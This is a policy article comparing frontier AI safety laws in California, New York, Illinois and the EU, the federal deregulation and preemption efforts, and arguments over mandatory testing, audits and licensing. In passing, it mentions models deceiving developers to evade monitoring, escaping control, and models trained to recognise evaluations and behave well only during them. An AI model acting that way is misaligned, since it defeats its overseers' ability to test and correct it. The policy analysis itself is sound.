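# Deregulation of frontier AI: compliance costs, innovation and the dispute over mandatory safety testing

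## What frontier AI rules require and what deregulation would remove

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Such models run inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and can write, program and carry out long tasks in many fields. Since 2023 governments have argued over whether the companies that build these models should have to check them for dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and tell a regulator or the public what they find. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written some of those duties into law. The US federal government has not, and under President Trump it has opposed the states that did.

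A compliance cost is what a developer spends on staff time, outside evaluators and paperwork to meet a rule. Developers would have spent some of that money without the rule, so the additional cost can be much smaller than the total. Deregulation here means repealing a binding duty, delaying it, overriding it from a higher level of government, or declining to pass it.

Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use the computing power spent on training as a stand-in, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). The three states set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The EU threshold is a tenth of that, 10²⁵, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies a weakness in such thresholds: a cheap "student" model can acquire many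 of the abilities of a large "teacher" model, yet EU guidance leaves the teacher's computing power out of the student's total. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky on other grounds, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

### Four duties under one name

Arguments about "mandatory safety testing" often slide between four different duties.

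The lightest requirement is publication. The developer must post its safety plan, describe each new model and report serious incidents, but it largely decides what to promise in the plan. Under a duty to test, the developer must examine its own model for dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone outside sees the work. In an outside audit, a third party may examine the model itself or only check that the company did what it said it would do. The heaviest requirement is government approval, or licensing, which bars the developer from releasing the model until an authority agrees, as with a new medicine.

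OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. None of the four laws below adopted licensing.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 and served as the template for the other two states' laws. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings estimated that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

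Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people face imminent death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers injury or death caused by loss of control or by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (its trained parameters), and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

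Large developers carry most of the load. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes, among other things:

- how it measures dangerous capabilities and what it does about them;
- how it uses outside evaluators;
- how it protects unreleased weights;
- how it handles risks from models that it uses only internally.

It must then follow that framework. Its release reports must summarise its risk assessments and their results. Gluck writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that this duty applies to all frontier developers, but the statute places it only on large ones. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

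A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

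California's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers. A small company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish and report, but it does not face these fines. New York and Illinois copied this arrangement.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was much stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that version prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments and signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The replacement text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains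 no ban on release and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Much of it follows California's SB 53 word for word, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and requires large developers to register with a new state office, renew every two years and help pay the office's running costs. The office may also add reporting requirements by regulation, which California's agencies cannot do.

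In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, the first US law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will be annual from 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law and on the quality of its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Senate-passed text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not require the auditor to test a model, so a company could pass by faithfully following a modest plan. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors at first, since accountants may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit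 experience or independence.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and adds heavier duties for those with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. According to the European Commission, providers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate the model's risks. Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* lists evaluation and reporting among the extra obligations. The EU rules also cover more kinds of risk than the American laws do. CSIS found that they cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

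These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, and the Commission's AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with them as its first tool. Limited resources may leave the office little choice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to work on general-purpose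 models by 2030.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
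| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Varies with severity, under the code of practice |
| Duty to test | Only through the developer's own framework | Only through the developer's own framework | Only through the developer's own framework | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, of compliance | No |
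| Approval before release | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Europe's maximum fine is much larger than California's. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. The European maximum rises with turnover once a company passes €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

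### Whether a model has to pass anything

None of the state laws names a test that a developer must run, and Gluck observes that SB 53 and RAISE leave open how much testing compliance takes. The obligation to test arises indirectly, because a large developer must publish how it assesses dangerous capabilities and how it weighs the results before a release, and it can be fined if it departs from what it published. A company that promises a bioweapons evaluation before each launch must therefore carry one out. But the company picks the evaluation and sets the level that counts as dangerous. It can also change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

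The EU makes evaluation itself a legal duty, but a provider does not need a certificate before releasing a model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* describes the Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market. This power is the closest any of the four laws comes to failing a model, and it does not depend on a fixed test that every model must take before release. The original RAISE Act would have come closer by banning models that posed an unreasonable risk. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have come closer. It would have required safety protocols and a means of full shutdown before training began, along with yearly independent audits.

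Repealing the state laws would remove the requirements to publish plans and report incidents, the Illinois audit requirement, and the penalties for developers that break their own commitments. None of these laws includes a licensing system. The federal government's separate interventions, both from June 2026, are the voluntary pre-release reviews under Executive Order 14409 and the export-control directive against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

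### Rules on AI decisions about people

A separate body of law governs AI that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. The EU AI Act calls such systems "high-risk" and requires them to have risk management, technical documentation, event logs and human oversight. These requirements can apply to any firm that makes or uses such a system, including a small recruitment-software company that has never trained a large model. In the United States, most state AI laws likewise concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts them with RAISE.

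Some arguments about frontier models wrongly use cost estimates for rules on products such as hiring tools. The cost of documenting one hiring tool does not indicate what SB 53 costs OpenAI, and multiplying that figure across thousands of firms produces a large total for a law that binds perhaps eight. The EU's labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes also cause confusion because they took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day that enforcement against general-purpose models began.

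### Repeal, delay and override since 2025

- January 2025: President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, in which President Biden had required developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to report safety-test results to the federal government.
- Mid-2025: Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, then dropped it. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended limiting AI funding for states whose rules might hinder its use.
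- 19 November 2025: The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify its technology rules.
- 11 December 2025: Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", in words that Mondaq quotes. The order also created a litigation task force.
- March 2026: The White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override the states.
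- 27 July 2026: The AI part of the Digital Omnibus entered into force.

The European delay has not changed the frontier rules. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems used in employment, education, credit and similar areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2028. While the proposal was still under negotiation, Lawfare noted that it did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

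American deregulation efforts have targeted state laws, so far with little effect on frontier AI rules. An executive order can direct lawsuits and attach conditions to some federal money, but it cannot repeal a state statute, and New York and Illinois both completed their laws after the December order. The usual argument for overriding state laws is the cost of complying with many different regimes. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state rules. For frontier models, however, the rules are nearly identical. Latham & Watkins expect a compliance programme built for California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit.

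### The bills in Congress

The main federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026 and later split up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes two relevant parts. One would override state laws on how developers build AI models but leave state rules on the use of AI in place; it would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The other, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations.

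Whether this amounts to deregulation depends on which parts pass. The override alone would remove the frontier duties in all three states without replacing them. Passing it with the FRONTIER Act would extend outside review, which only Illinois now requires, to the whole country.

By mid-September 2026 none of the bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He said the bills could be combined for a floor vote in December. The Senate would also have to agree. At the start of December no federal statute had displaced the state laws, and the New York act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

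## The case against mandatory testing and disclosure

The case against requiring frontier developers to test their models and publish the results draws on six claims. Three are economic: users gain more from new models than developers do, compliance favours large firms, and foreign rivals will not wait. The others are that lawmakers will choose the wrong tests, that officials will abuse the power to approve releases, and that existing law already punishes unsafe products. Few people make all six claims, and most opponents of mandatory testing accept some rules.

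### Who makes the case

President Trump goes furthest in opposing regulation. In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development, he wrote that strong regulation would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Two weeks later, he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The signatories also acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

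Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the 2025 budget bill, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. In September 2026 he blocked a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and given it access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz does support some AI legislation. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes his work on a catastrophic-risk bill with Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He also co-sponsored a bill on parental controls for chatbots, according to CNA's *US lawmakers take on AI chatbots, fraud in new bills*.

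The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts a narrow federal law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) favours light-touch regulation that deals with "core concerns". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he adds the condition that the federal statute must override state laws. He also welcomed the voluntary commitment as in many ways a positive step, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026).

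Two other analysts focus on costs and competition: Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025. A year later it accepted outside assessment under the voluntary commitment, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "a significant positive step".

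### Users gain more than developers do

A developer's accounts record what customers pay, which can be much less than the product is worth to them. Suppose users value three months of a new model's work at $5 billion, and the developer charges them $1 billion and spends $400 million running it. A three-month delay then costs the developer $600 million in profit and costs users $4 billion in value beyond what they would have paid. A regulator who counted only the developer's loss would miss most of the cost.

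In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Chilson (2025) says competition had benefited users by making advanced image generation free to anyone and lowering the price of access to language models. He does not estimate what users would lose from a testing rule. In *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), the libertarian magazine Reason calls the possible gains to humanity "enormous" and warns that a federal power to take over dangerous models would discourage people from building better ones. The opinion newsletter The Dossier, in *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, asks what a slowdown would mean for a man with advanced cancer whose treatment depends on the next model.

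AI models can also harm people who never bought them, such as a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack, and the developer's accounts omit those losses. Users waiting for a new model still have the old one, so they lose only the difference in value between the two. To settle the matter, economists would need to compare that difference with the harm that testing prevents. The harm is much harder to measure because it includes rare disasters that may never happen.

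The premise applies mainly to rules that delay a release, such as Warner's 45-day rule, and less to a requirement to publish a safety plan, which need not cause any delay.

### Compliance costs protect incumbents

Writing a safety framework takes lawyers and engineers about as long at a small company as at a large one, so the cost takes up a bigger share of the small company's budget. Chilson also draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often shape regulation to keep competitors out. Chilson thinks President Biden's approach to AI had this flaw, because it drew the biggest companies into setting standards that would have disadvantaged smaller ones.

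In *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity argues that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could easily ask for licensing when his company already had billions in support. The R Street Institute, in *Winning the AI Future*, expects overlapping rules to burden start-ups and open-source developers most. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules could push some services out of states altogether (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

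In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) argues that official estimates understate compliance costs and that smaller innovators may bear a disproportionate share. He adds, "None of this is to say that the costs might not be justified." Much of his analysis concerns California privacy rules that reach tens of thousands of businesses, so it provides little evidence about frontier developers.

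Legislators drafted the state frontier laws with this problem in mind. The laws' computing threshold exempts most start-ups, and their revenue threshold spares smaller developers the heaviest duties. The incumbents also do not behave as Stigler's theory would predict, since OpenAI once asked for licensing while Meta rejected even a voluntary code. Better evidence would be the share of their budgets that the smallest covered developers spend on compliance, and whether fewer companies try to reach the frontier now that the laws apply.

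### Lawmakers will choose the wrong tests

In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea because another study could delay action further.

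Cruz said that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to the whole European method. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, he contrasts Europe's detailed, precautionary rules, which he calls "regulate-first", with an American "try-first" approach. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) finds it practical in principle to make companies evaluate a model before using it to build the next one, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that the model was safe enough.

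Lawyers who advise companies on the EU rules have the opposite complaint. Oliver Howley, a partner at the law firm Proskauer, told TechRepublic that the rules "leave too much open to interpretation" and that some companies had delayed European launches because they could not tell how to comply. The two complaints are stronger together, because tests named in a statute may soon be out of date, but leaving them open means companies cannot be sure what the law requires.

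California, New York and Illinois avoid part of this problem by letting each developer choose its tests and revise its plan. The premise applies more strongly to Warner's bill, under which a federal board would set enforceable technical standards, although a board can revise its standards faster than Congress can amend a law. The value of such standards depends on how quickly boards revise them in practice and whether the required tests still detect dangerous abilities in models released a year or two later.

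### Officials will abuse a power to approve releases

When an official can hold back a valuable model, its developer has a reason to please that official, by hiring former staff, praising the president or dropping a lawsuit. The industry could gain influence over the agency, known as regulatory capture, and get dangerous models approved, or the government could abuse its power by delaying safe models from companies it dislikes. Because tests of frontier models require judgement, outsiders may be unable to tell either failure from an honest decision.

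Cruz objected to Warner's bill partly on these grounds. He said it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". Chilson also criticises the Trump administration. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In testimony later that month, Chilson (2026) cited an essay he had published with Thierer, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI?" Whatever Just Happened to Anthropic*. The FDA, the US agency that approves medicines, is the usual example of heavy regulation in this debate.

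The administration then decided to keep its framework for voluntary pre-release testing secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the secrecy invites suspicion of any result. People may think a model passed because of the company's political standing, or that the government blocked it because of a grudge. The article also warns that a nominally voluntary process could become as prescriptive as licensing.

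De Mooy (2026) offers the strongest reply in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, arguing that the danger lies in discretion and that good procedure can limit it. She wants published thresholds, fixed time limits and accountability for decisions. Export controls on encryption worked this way for decades, with public limits on key length and classified methods of assessment. Records of approvals would show whether she is right. If companies close to the government got faster decisions only when the criteria were secret, procedure would be the remedy. If they also got faster decisions under published criteria, the critics would have a case against any approval power.

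Deregulation can create the same kind of discretion. Cruz's 2025 bill would let companies request waivers from certain federal regulations for two years at a time, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group quoted in *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*, alleged that the administration could use the waivers to "dole out favors" to large technology companies.

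None of the state laws gives officials the power to approve models, so this premise does not count against them. It is relevant to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

### Existing law already punishes unsafe products

Opponents argue that a legal duty to test mostly adds paperwork to work that developers would do anyway. Under product liability law, an injured person can sue the maker of a defective product. A business customer can sue for breach of contract, and any customer can switch to a competitor. A company that expects such losses has a reason to test before release. It also knows its own model better than an agency does, so it can choose the tests that find the most problems for the money.

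Cruz defended his waiver bill by pointing to existing law. "A regulatory sandbox is not a free pass," he said, because AI companies must still follow "the same laws as everyone else" (Insurance Journal, *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies*, 2025). Lorica would govern AI through each industry's existing laws by default. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Cato's Frazier (2026) would reserve new governance for clear market failures and for cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development.

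Trump relies more on reputation and good character than on the courts. He has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). He told a reporter that technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people."

People are already using liability law against AI companies. OpenAI faces several product liability suits, including one from the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly coached him on methods of self-harm. Such a case has an identifiable victim, a record of the conversation and a defendant that can pay.

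Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a developer with $50 billion in assets has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $50 million, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster. The Fox News opinion article *AI raises the stakes for national security* argues that national security "requires prevention, not punishment after the fact".

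Court rulings on whether a developer is liable when a criminal misuses its model would help show how far existing law reaches, as would insurers' willingness to cover catastrophic AI harm and any change in companies' testing after they lose a case. Cruz himself may favour stronger liability. WLRN cites a Politico report that drafts of his bill with Thune and Klobuchar would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

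### Rivals abroad will not wait

Opponents argue that if American rules slow only American companies, Chinese developers will catch up and the dangerous models will arrive anyway. The United States would then have given up its lead without making anyone safer. Cruz describes AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. The White House argued in March 2026 that differing state rules would hold back American companies and could lead the country to lose its lead in AI, in a statement quoted in Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, pointed to about 1,200 state bills as a sign of "50 states going in 50 different directions".

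Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* replies that most such bills never become law, and that few of those that do regulate private companies' use or development of AI. The three state laws on frontier models are also nearly identical. The China argument has also met resistance. At a Texas festival in September 2026, Representative Jodey Arrington, a Republican, said the country should err on the side of innovation. A former chief executive of the job site Indeed called his argument about needing to beat China false (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*).

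A rule threatens the American lead only if it delays releases by a long time compared with that lead. Whether it does depends on how many days each requirement adds to a release and how many months separate the best American and Chinese models.

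## The case for binding rules, and its split over licensing and disclosure

People who want binding rules for frontier developers agree more about the problem than the remedy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks a licensing agency would hold too much power and would instead have private inspectors check companies' safety claims. Neither would leave safety to the companies alone, and supporters of both approaches give much the same reasons why.

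### Harm that falls on outsiders

The economic argument for binding rules is that AI can cause externalities, meaning harms or benefits to people outside a transaction. Suppose another month of testing costs a developer $200 million in profit and lowers the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. The extra month prevents $1 billion of expected harm, five times what it costs the developer. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make the developer bear only a tenth of the damage, the month saves it only $100 million in expected losses, so it releases the model without the extra testing. Testing for another month would still be a net loss for society if the delay cost users more than $800 million, which is why the two sides argue so much about the cost of delay.

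Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative proposals, says that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, notes that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined the effort to patch them. An attacker with the same ability could do damage far beyond the developer's customers.

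An externality is a reason to make developers take into account the harm they impose on others, but a tax, stricter liability or compulsory insurance could also do that. The externality therefore does not by itself justify mandatory testing and disclosure.

### What developers know and others do not

Customers who can judge a model's code still can't tell whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. A government can find out only if the developer shares its results or lets someone else test the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found that the industry had no settled norms of transparency, and identified gaps in what companies reveal about their data, safety practices, testing before release and effects after it. Governor Newsom had asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047.

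Companies may also keep quiet about past incidents. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks unclear wording in the EU's reporting duty may partly explain the silence. The two cases support the claim that outsiders know too little, but they also show that a legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that companies will report them.

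### Competition, and harm that nobody can undo

A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers and researchers to one that does not. A binding law removes that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies. He has an interest in how fast his rivals move, so his statement is weak evidence. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release in April 2026, though no law required it to.

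The last shared premise explains why supporters want rules that apply before harm occurs. After most accidents, a manufacturer can recall the product and a court can order compensation, but courts cannot compensate people killed by an epidemic, and authorities cannot recall a model's weights after a developer has published them.

This premise needs an estimate of how likely severe harm is, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about that. A one-in-a-million chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $1 million, which would not justify delaying a valuable model for a month. At one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance if a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

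### Whether safety rules slow innovation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He disputes three assumptions behind it: that a lead won through deregulation would last, that rules slow innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country more secure.

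He counters the first by citing the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A lead that lasts only months is worth less, but it also weakens the case for testing in one country. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months and publish the weights, an American test delays the danger only by those months.

Abiri answers the second assumption by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, and acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technologies. This supports the view that good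 rules can cost little, but it does not show that they speed up an industry as a whole. A carmaker can sell the better battery that an emissions standard encourages it to build, but most of an AI developer's customers will never notice the better safeguards encouraged by a test for bioweapons knowledge.

His third argument is the strongest. He expects a race without rules to bring more cyberattacks and misinformation, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. If so, a country could lose more security by racing than it gained. That could justify a rule even if it slowed innovation considerably, but it is no reason to expect a smaller slowdown.

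The case for binding rules does not depend on Abiri's stronger claim. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside Anthropic's proposals in June 2026, Amodei accepts that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, but he still wants more of it.

### A test before release

By July 2026 Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They disagreed about what should happen when a model did badly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that Anthropic's proposal lets the government block a release, while the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block one.

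Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States. A qualified third party would test each frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

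Anthropic would apply its rules to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with few sales. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and grow with repeated violations. The company also opposes any federal override of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

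Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds partly address that charge by exempting small developers, but they give no relief to a company that is large enough to cross them and still much smaller than Anthropic.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis proposes a standards body to test frontier models, funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government. He compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.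 The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write some that developers had never seen, so that they could not train their models to pass.

The plan defines a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks. This definition would cover a small but very capable "student" model, which a computing threshold can miss. Hassabis exempts only models below the frontier, whoever makes them. A start-up would therefore have to submit a model that reached the benchmark scores, although TechCentral, a South African technology news site, describes start-ups as exempt.

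Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much. He has said that under voluntary compliance the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". TechCentral also reports his view that comparable bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. The compulsory stage would meet his objection, but Hassabis sets no date for it and does not specify who would decide that the tests had been shown to work.

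Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, has argued since his 2023 Senate testimony for something closer to drug approval, in which regulators compare a new medicine's benefits with its risks before doctors can prescribe it. He would require a similar check for models deployed on a large scale, which could include models well below the frontier. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he welcomed the plan but insisted on independent experts, partly because the US government was considering taking a stake in AI companies.

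Marcus's version would require more of a regulator than Amodei's. An aviation-style agency could look only for four dangers, while a drug-style one would also have to estimate the benefits of a product with thousands of uses. Marcus also wants the process to be transparent, but a reader of his newsletter objected that developers could train models to recognise a published test and behave well during it, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. Secret tests would reduce the problem but make it harder to tell whether the tester had been fair.

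### The objection to a power to block

Ball objects to licensing partly because a general-purpose technology creates so many kinds of risk that he doubts a single agency could handle them all. He also expects both the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on the agency, and calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power".

Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers he identifies, tie its use to a third party's assessment, and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These safeguards limit the scope of the power better than they protect it from company pressure, because an official would still make the final decision and the companies would know whom to pressure.

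Both sides cite the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Anthropic claimed it had tested the model with officials and been assured it was safe. The Cato Institute (2026) writes that the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Cato calls the outcome "a licensing system in disguise" and sees it as a warning against going further.

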